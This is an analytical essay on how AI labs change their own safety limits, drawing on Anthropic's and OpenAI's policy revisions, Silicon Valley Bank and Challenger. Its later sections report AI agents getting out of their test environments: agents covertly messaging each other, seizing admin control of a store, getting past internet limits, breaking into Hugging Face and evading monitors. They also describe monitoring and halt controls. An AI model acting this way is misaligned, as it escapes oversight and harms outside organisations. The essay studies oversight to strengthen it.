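When someone overrides a limit-setter's finding, the lab should record both sides of the disagreement. The finding stays as written, and whoever overrules it adds a signed explanation. The lab continues to describe the model as over the limit. When it releases the model, it discloses the override, even if it has to withhold some technical details.

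At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends removing this power. But someone must be able to overrule the group when it is wrong, which is a reason to move the power to the board instead.

The board's Safety and Security Committee may already have enough authority. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a model's release. That right is of little use if the committee learns of a dispute only after the launch. OpenAI could require the advisory group to send every unresolved objection to the committee, and could delay the launch until the committee replies.

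Emergencies don't justify a general power to skip the limit-setter. OpenAI already has a fast track for its advisory group to handle urgent reports when a severe risk develops.

### How Silicon Valley Bank ended a breach

Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023. In its review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's executives for not managing basic risks, the bank's board for not holding them accountable, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

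The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Depositors could withdraw their money much sooner. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, this mismatch had caused the bank to breach its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the bank dealt with the breach by changing its modelling assumptions about the duration of its deposits, which left the risk itself in place.

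Suppose a bank holds $100 billion in bonds, financed by $90 billion in deposits and $10 billion of shareholders' money. The bonds have a duration of five years, so they lose about 5% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. A rise of two points would cost the bank about $10 billion.

Deposits offset part of the loss, because a bank that pays low interest on them benefits when market rates rise. The longer depositors stay, the larger this benefit. With an assumed duration of one year, the deposits offset 2% of $90 billion, or $1.8 billion, and the bank loses $8.2 billion overall, which is 82% of shareholders' money. If staff change the assumed duration to four years, the offset becomes $7.2 billion and the loss falls to $2.8 billion, or 28%. A bank with a limit of 40% is then no longer in breach, although it holds the same bonds and its depositors can leave just as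 quickly.

Silicon Valley Bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising interest rates. After it failed its own stress tests for running out of cash, it changed the assumptions so that the risk measured lower, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Management didn't give the full board adequate information about the bank's risks. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) adds that managers emphasised growth and failed to build the controls that growth required.

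The bank told shareholders that its chief risk officer gave up the role at the end of April 2022 and that a successor arrived around the end of the year. The vacancy may have made the problem harder to correct, because as rates climbed that year, no permanent officer was in place to ask the board to restore the old deposit assumptions or the hedges. It can't explain the original problem, since the breaches began about five years earlier and the bank changed its deposit assumptions in the month the officer stepped down.

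A rule that protected only the wording of the limit would have missed all this, because the bank never needed to change the limit.

### Telling learning from convenience

A lab that never changed its limits would be ignoring what it learned. Outsiders usually can't know why a limit was changed, but they can ask three questions about the change that don't depend on the motive.

The most useful test of who gained from a change to a risk limit is whether any model, launch or training run would have had a different result under the old text. If none would, the lab's reasons for the change matter much less.

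One check on a change to a risk limit is whether new evidence about the risk or its measurement came before it. An approaching deadline doesn't count, because it doesn't make a model safer.

Honest mistakes should leave some risk limits too strict and others too loose, so corrections should go both ways over time. If the changes all run in one direction, some of them may not be corrections of honest mistakes.

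Silicon Valley Bank does badly on all three. Its managers avoided the cost of reducing the risk. Interest rates were rising in April 2022, which gives depositors a reason to move their money sooner, so the evidence was against the new assumption. And its changes to how it measured both interest-rate and cash risk made the bank look safer. Its staff may have believed in their assumptions, but the bank still needed someone else to check them.

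### Anthropic's three late days

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes changes to the policy easier to question. Under the first version, from September 2023, the company had to evaluate its models at least every three months. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. The new version, 2.0, extended the interval to six months.

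Anthropic explained that the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It also reported that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and using the best one. In one area, the tests weren't explicitly designed to provide the sixfold safety margin the policy required, because nobody could yet predict that margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

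SaferAI, a non-profit that rates labs' safety policies, objected at the time that version 2.0 as a whole replaced precise commitments with vaguer ones.

The longer interval partly passes the evidence test, since Anthropic had just seen that more time produced better tests. But a three-day delay supports only a slightly longer interval, and doubling it could let a dangerous new capability go unnoticed for up to three months longer. The measured team benefits from fewer interruptions, but the public benefits only if the tests improve enough to make up for being less frequent.

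A waiver would have solved the immediate problem. The testers could have asked for one more week, and Anthropic could have kept the three-month rule while it collected evidence from several rounds. It could also have kept a quick test every three months and added a thorough one every six.

### Two changes shortly before a launch

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it required against theft of its more capable models. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", employees working for or controlled by a foreign government, from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders as well as state-compromised ones. Anthropic therefore no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee who decided to steal a model for private reasons.

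Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic calls the amendment a minor revision and refers readers to a changelog for details. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, objected within days that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute to be able to meet it.

The new text is defensible because some employees need access to a model to do their jobs, and protecting it from the most skilled of them is very difficult. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 had listed measures against insiders, such as requiring several people to authorise access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic may have kept all of these measures when it narrowed the standard.

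But the difficulty of stopping skilled employees was not new in May 2025, and the change helped a launch that was days away. Under the rule for models already under test, Anthropic would have had to judge Opus 4 by the old footnote. If Anthropic couldn't meet that standard, the limit-setter could have granted a public waiver with a date for stronger protections. Customers would have received the same model on the same day, and the public would have known that its protections fell short.

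The next example is harder to judge. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, it judged that its new models hadn't crossed the threshold. That result wasn't obvious, because Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

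Anthropic published a marked-up comparison of the old and new policies, as a good procedure requires. The one-line reason it gave for the change is legitimate, because a threshold that doesn't match the threat can be too easy or too hard to cross. But readers can't tell from this reason whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross, or whether the tests on Mythos 5 prompted the revision.

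Anthropic could answer both questions by judging Mythos 5 against the old and new thresholds and publishing both results together. If the model stays below both, the timing of the change is harmless. If it crosses only the old threshold, Anthropic should publish the evidence that convinced it that threshold was wrong, and the date it obtained that evidence.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the largest change to its policy on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 ended its general commitment to pause training or delay deployment if it couldn't provide the safeguards a model required. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

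Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons. First, thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong claim that they were safe but didn't prove that they were dangerous. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for more advanced models by itself. The policy's example was the highest level of model security in a study by RAND, a research institute. RAND considered that level "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

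The company acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. Instead, it separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the industry should do. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap with nonbinding public goals that it will grade itself against.

This change is fairly well supported by evidence. Anthropic had more than two years of experience with its old policy and published its reasoning at length. But the same experience also supports other responses. If tests can't establish whether a model is dangerous, a lab could widen its safety margins or pay for better tests. Because governments haven't acted, it would hurt Anthropic to pause alone, but their inaction doesn't make the models less dangerous.

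Anthropic also said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. That is the right time to change a limit, but Anthropic was already close to one of those levels. On February 10, it had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the old, entry-level threshold for AI research. The new policy set a much higher threshold for automated research. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, much as the old rule would have required once a model crossed the threshold, so the public kept some of the old rule's protection in that case.

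Five weeks later, Anthropic made a smaller change that could matter nearly as much. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to AI capabilities overall or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose overall capabilities in version 3.1, and describes this as a clarification that doesn't significantly change the policy.

But the two readings could produce different results. If researchers work twice as fast but have no more computing power, overall progress probably won't double. The median estimate among employees Anthropic surveyed that February was that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. Those estimates could have satisfied the reading Anthropic rejected, though they were rough guesses by a few people, and Anthropic may always have intended the stricter test.

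### The direction of Anthropic's changes

Anthropic has added controls as well as loosening limits. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. In April 2026, it authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

Of the six changes that are fairly easy to classify, four loosened the policy or favored the looser reading: the longer testing interval, the insider exclusion, the end of the pause commitment and the clarified research threshold. The new weapons threshold and the Trust's new power tightened it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least four of six would loosen the policy about 34% of the time (22 ÷ 64), so the count alone is weak evidence of a bias toward loosening.

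It also gives a footnote the same weight as a commitment to stop building models. The changes that loosened Anthropic's rules mostly affected what the company must do before it can proceed, while the Trust's new power affected who can criticise it. Critics have a better argument if they focus on how much each change allows. Even by that measure, version 3.0 is mixed, because it also introduced Risk Reports and outside review.

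### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite and its competitor clause

OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with the current version on April 15, 2025. The beta tracked persuasion as a danger and set a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. The current version leaves persuasion to other company policies. OpenAI argued that society as a whole has to deal with the problem and that persuasion doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response didn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

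In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic welcomed the rewritten framework's attention to the risk of misaligned models inside the company, but thought it wasn't much of a commitment because its passages on safeguards generally didn't state how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

The new version also allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

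The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can use a rival's unprotected model. The conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its rules in secret, but they let the least careful company influence everyone else's standard. For example, if a rival's filters block 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could lower its own from 99% to 60% and still be more protective than the rival.

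Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and each lab that relaxes its safeguards in response adds 0.1 percentage points. Each lab can claim that its own contribution is small, but once ten labs have relaxed their safeguards, the yearly risk has doubled to about 2%.

A safer clause would let the limit-setter, rather than the executives who face the competition, decide whether the conditions apply. Any reduction would expire after a few months, or sooner if the competitor fixed its model. The reduced standard would also have to stay well above the rival's, for example by letting filters drop no lower than 95%.

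OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to that assessment, so a rival's release could make the group more willing to accept a given set of safeguards without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it. OpenAI could fix this by applying the same conditions whenever a competitor's model affects the outcome.

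### What OpenAI specified before it named Astra Critical

OpenAI argued that its safeguards for Astra were sufficient and didn't invoke the competitor clause. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

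On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It then described its controls in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had described | State of the work on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of model weights, monitoring of all Astra agents | Work that didn't meet the new controls paused |
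| August 18 | Detailed rules on isolating untrusted code and on responding to alerts | Some training and testing under way; many workloads still paused |
| August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place for large training runs | Large run for a future version restarted |
| September 1 | Safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model, with some test results | Astra named Critical |
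| September 3 | Alignment tests before internal use; monitoring whenever outside users let Astra use tools | Astra released |

Under the August 18 rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), breaking into one workload must not by itself give a model access to the internet. The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't rule out a false alarm on the most serious alerts within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

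Whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. In OpenAI's favour, the framework doesn't require the standard to be public or part of the framework. OpenAI announced its first controls within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, and had described many more by the time it confirmed the designation on September 1. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, at considerable cost, on its latest models intended for release.

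On a stricter reading, the August 7 list gave measures but no test of whether they were enough. OpenAI was still defining its security requirements over the following weeks, while some work on Astra continued. The framework requires extreme caution with models that have reached the Critical level and with those that a lab forecasts will reach it. A cautious limit-setter could reasonably have stopped all further development, except the tests needed to write the standard, until the standard was complete.

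The public record doesn't show who approved the standard, because none of OpenAI's four announcements between August 7 and September 3 names the Safety Advisory Group or the executive who made the final decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI released Astra before finishing the rewrite.

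OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, a large improvement on the 59% refused by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other safeguards could catch some of the remaining 8.5%. The framework requires staff to set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work, but OpenAI didn't publish one with this result. Without it, readers can't tell whether the refusal training passed, because 91.5% would meet a threshold of 90% but not one of 95%.

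At launch, OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to sabotage a task. The company considered this acceptable because Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions in the first place. That judgement may well be right, but a written standard could have settled before the launch how much residual risk was acceptable.

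By the three tests, OpenAI's new controls look much more like a result of learning than of convenience. They followed a serious security incident and new results on Astra, made OpenAI's rules stricter, and slowed its research. OpenAI still gained from being able to write the standard and then, within four weeks, decide that Astra met it.

OpenAI has since begun to write more down in advance, starting with its September guidelines for training runs, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that, by November, every research workload involving AI agents had to be linked to an approved safety case. A central system can now block further output from a workload within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop it. For these controls to act as a check on the measured team, OpenAI would need someone outside that team to approve the safety cases.

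The 2025 framework has the same halt rule for models rated Critical in biology or AI self-improvement. OpenAI could specify the standards for such models now, including how well each safeguard must work, before it has a model that must meet them.

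## How the separation weakens under launch pressure at AI labs

The people who set a lab's risk limits can gradually lose control even if the limits, procedures and job titles stay the same. This can happen through ordinary decisions that each seem reasonable, such as keeping a launch date or closing an alert that looks like the previous one. Public evidence about such decisions is patchy and comes mostly from people who left the labs and from the companies' own accounts of accidents.

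### Fixed dates and missing resources

When a company sets a launch date before testing starts, any delay in finishing the model leaves less time for tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date its leaders had chosen beforehand. Employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

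Both accounts could be true, because a team can complete every test on its list and still learn less than it planned to. In the earlier hacking example, the limit is 20% and the model solves 15% of the tasks. Suppose the testers can run 100 tasks a week and plan to take four weeks. A score of 15% on 400 tasks has an upper bound of 17.9%, so the model passes even under the cautious rule. If the model arrives three weeks late and the launch date stays the same, the testers can run only 100 tasks. The same score then has an upper bound of 20.9%, so the model fails under the cautious rule.

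Under the cautious rule, the lost weeks count against the launch team, which gives it a reason to move the launch date. If the lab looks only at the score, the model passes with or without those weeks, and losing them has no consequence for the launch team.

Computing power can run short in the same way. OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% it had been promised, according to Fortune's sources. Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his criticism of the company's priorities. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it, but he didn't mention the 20%.

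### Departures and vacant posts

Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024, only about 16 of roughly 30 OpenAI employees who had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left earlier that year, described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". Some may instead have left for better jobs.

More safety staff left in 2026, including the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. But departures don't prove that a post was left vacant, and Saachi Jain was head of safety by August. The clearest example of a vacancy is still Silicon Valley Bank, which had no permanent chief risk officer for most of 2022.

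Losing an official who sets risk limits can weaken her office even if she is replaced quickly. Suppose she accepted a launch team's promise to fix a weak safeguard within a month. Unless she wrote the promise down, her successor won't know to ask about it.

### Safety staff who share the launch team's goals

The person a lab appoints to the post can also gradually come to want what the launch team wants. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, was well placed to see how this might happen, having led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

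OpenAI publishes a safety report with each major launch, so a launch needs the report. The people who write it may judge themselves partly by whether they finish on time. They can do careful, honest work and still start to treat the launch as already decided.

On October 3, Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic called *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He argued that the problem lay deeper than specific rules or new laws. He believes OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His criticism carries some weight because he helped write the rules and could easily have defended them.

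He objected in particular to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Safety staff who believe in this practice don't need to be pressured into supporting a launch, because they see it as a safety measure that teaches the company about risk, and see a delay as a lost chance to learn.

This belief is partly right, because some problems appear only when many people use a model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now regrets helping to spread the idea. In comments quoted by thezvi, he still accepts that companies should learn from real use, but he objects to releasing models with known flaws when the only gain is faster shipping. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success. He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people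 will have learned this through iterative deployment.

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. The company has done both, though mostly after its models had caused trouble outside the company.

### Vaughan on the normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept warning signs. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in cold weather, letting hot gas escape.

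Engineers first found damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any. They investigated, worked out how much damage the seal could tolerate, noted that a second ring backed up the first, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they repeated the process and accepted that too.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, a sign of danger appears, and people officially recognise it, review the evidence, decide the risk is acceptable and launch. That decision then becomes the starting point for the next review. The engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and Vaughan rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

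Successful flights made each decision look better than it was. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38% (0.96^24).

Something similar could happen at a lab. Suppose a monitoring system alerts staff that a model tried to reach the internet during a test. They spend a day investigating, find that the firewall blocked the attempt, and continue. By the tenth alert, someone closes the case in five minutes because the previous nine were harmless. The lab's rule still requires staff to investigate every attempt, and they can say they did.

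### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In its technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI describes in detail how its staff responded to such warnings. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do.

In May 2026, agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal software store. An internal team noticed the notes around May 26, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.

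The agents' activity crashed the store on July 4, and responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline on July 5, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

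OpenAI's account of these weeks doesn't identify who approved the tests or their restart. The on-call staff could advise on whether to stop, but OpenAI doesn't explain who would have decided if they had recommended stopping. The company now promises to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart, which suggests these rights weren't clear enough in June. Staff who receive the most serious alerts can now end an experiment themselves.

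In its report, OpenAI describes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee as reviewers of the investigation and the repairs. It doesn't describe either group taking part in the decisions of June and early July.

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13. Their report concentrates on how the agents worked together. METR thanked OpenAI for about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and called this an excellent precedent. But the period began on the day the tests restarted, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for information about the advice of June 27 and the repairs of July 5 and 6.

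The events partly fit Vaughan's account. Twice, staff saw a sign of danger, reviewed it and let the tests continue. The second time, they had just made repairs that gave them reason to feel safer. But the account fits the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents less well, because normalisation requires people to get used to a danger they keep seeing. According to OpenAI, those leaders didn't know in early July that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

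Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from people who need it, even though nobody is hiding it. This seems closer to what happened at OpenAI, where one team saw the message board in May and leaders elsewhere still didn't know its significance in July. A person who set risk limits and held a veto wouldn't have known either unless someone told them.

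OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response. It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, the June alert also reached the right staff in time, and they advised against stopping the test.

There is no public evidence that a launch date influenced that advice. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so any pressure may have come from wanting to finish a test. Someone who sets risk limits but can block only launches would have had no power over that test.

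### Objections that people stop raising

On the evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence. The engineers couldn't calculate exactly how the cold would affect the seals, and people at NASA tended to value numbers over intuition. Thiokol's managers then met privately and approved the launch.

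In Vaughan's account, people with doubts can fall silent even when no one threatens them, because they have accepted similar risks before, lack the kind of proof their colleagues respect, and assume that someone better informed would object if the danger were real.

Time pressure can have the same result, because someone preparing a safety report may have no time to argue about the previous one. Robinson wrote that he should have stayed at OpenAI and fought to change its thinking, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

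Fear is another possible cause, and it has become a bigger concern at OpenAI since the company dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on October 1, 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports Balesni saying that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. On October 8, the three dismissed researchers published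 a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, saying that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. OpenAI also said, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but it didn't say what the breach was.

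The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises later Wall Street Journal reporting on the background. OpenAI began investigating after a September article about Astra's design. It suspected the three researchers of passing design details, partly through disappearing messages, to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. The researchers deny breaking any rules, and according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026), they also deny being the source of the article.

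The public record doesn't show who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its remaining researchers may not know which messages weren't allowed, so their safest choice is to say less to outsiders. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules with invented examples, which wouldn't require it to discuss the three researchers.

When individuals become more cautious about speaking up, a flaw that several of them noticed can go unreported. Suppose five engineers notice the same flaw. If each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 97%. If each engineer's chance drops to 10%, that figure falls to 41%.

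There is less testimony of this kind about Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), so his letter is weak evidence about Anthropic's limits. thezvi thinks Anthropic works much harder than other labs on its safety culture, but thezvi has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they think they are better at running things than their rivals.

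### California's allegations

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

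Bonta describes the breach as the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping their test environment, and says the breach was one of 80 known incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the breach, OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to understand and correct its models' behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

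No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's own report supports the allegation that its staff missed signs, but the allegation that the company acted "knowingly" needs more evidence. Bonta would have a stronger case if he could show that someone with authority over the tests understood the danger and continued anyway.

He may be able to find out who approved the tests, because the state can seek internal messages and testimony if the case proceeds. His office sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in September and complains that the company hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

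### When the labs stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed a lot of work in 2026, at considerable cost to themselves.

| Decision in 2026 | What came before it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| July 20–25: OpenAI stops the ExploitGym tests, then all work on the research model involved | A security alert and evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach | After harm to outsiders |
| August: OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, and training of models meant for release for two weeks | The breach, and signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capability | After the breach, but before Astra's release |
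| August: Anthropic reports pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | After harm to outsiders |
| September: OpenAI pauses further training and tool use by its most capable models | An agent had bypassed internet restrictions during training | After earlier intrusions |
| September: OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Before release |

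Anthropic described its pause in an August 31 post and said it had also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside organisations. Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. Press Trust of India reported that an agent triggered the pause by getting around internet restrictions on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

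GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a lab's internal checks can stop a launch. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI found this in its own tests and gave up a planned release before any customer could use the model.

But OpenAI made the decision under heavy public scrutiny. It received a subpoena from California in the same month, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving unauthorised access. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

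It is also unclear who made these decisions. OpenAI's security responders acted within hours on July 20, but the company's report doesn't say who stopped all work on the research model five days later. Jain publicly explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, though she may not have made it. Anthropic presented its pause as a company decision.

If Altman decided to shelve the model himself, that would be evidence of his own caution, and a successor might be less careful. A stronger test of separation would be a launch that the chief executive wanted and the limit-setter blocked. Neither company has publicly described such a case, though such disputes may have happened in private.

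### Lack of expertise or lack of independence

Robinson's essay also gives a different explanation for these failures. As far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors or keeping the financial system stable. He wants labs to rely more on such people. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, is quoted by thezvi as calling the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". If they are right, a separate office staffed by people without such experience could repeat the same mistakes.

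If limit-setters lack independence, we should find that someone who understood the danger objected, and that a superior overruled them or denied them resources. If they lack expertise instead, we should find that the people with authority looked at the warning and misjudged it.

The Hugging Face breach looks more like the result of a lack of expertise. OpenAI's account contains no sign that the on-call staff wanted to stop the test in June and were overruled. They knew agents were moving through the network in an unintended way but advised against stopping. An independent office with the same training might well have given the same advice.

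Someone from aviation or nuclear power might have stopped the test until OpenAI could show that the agents were under control. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm on the most serious alerts is a version of this approach. It helps an engineer on a night shift act with some of an expert's caution, even if she isn't an expert.

The 2024 cases look more like a lack of independence than a lack of expertise. Leike was an expert on controlling advanced AI, and hiring more experts wouldn't have given his team the computing power it was missing. The staff who tested GPT-4o knew a week was tight, but their leaders had chosen the launch date.

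NASA's history also suggests that expertise alone is not enough. In 1986, the agency and its contractors employed some of the world's best engineers. Those engineers had persuaded themselves to accept damaged seals, and when some of them finally objected, their managers had the power to launch anyway. Safety specialists recruited by labs from other industries could also give in to pressure to meet a launch date if they report to the executive who set it.

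The available evidence doesn't show what happened at OpenAI after the on-call staff gave their advice on June 27. If someone else wanted to stop the test and was refused, the case for independence is much stronger. If everyone who saw the alert agreed to continue, OpenAI mainly needs people who would have recognised the danger, and a rule that stops the test while they investigate.

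## Setting some limits outside the company

Separation inside a company ends at the board, because the directors who settle disputes over limits are also responsible for the company's growth. A limit-setter whose job is protected can block a launch and take the dispute to the board, but if the directors want the launch as much as the chief executive does, nobody else in the company can stop it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is only a partial exception, because it can't veto the text of the company's limits.

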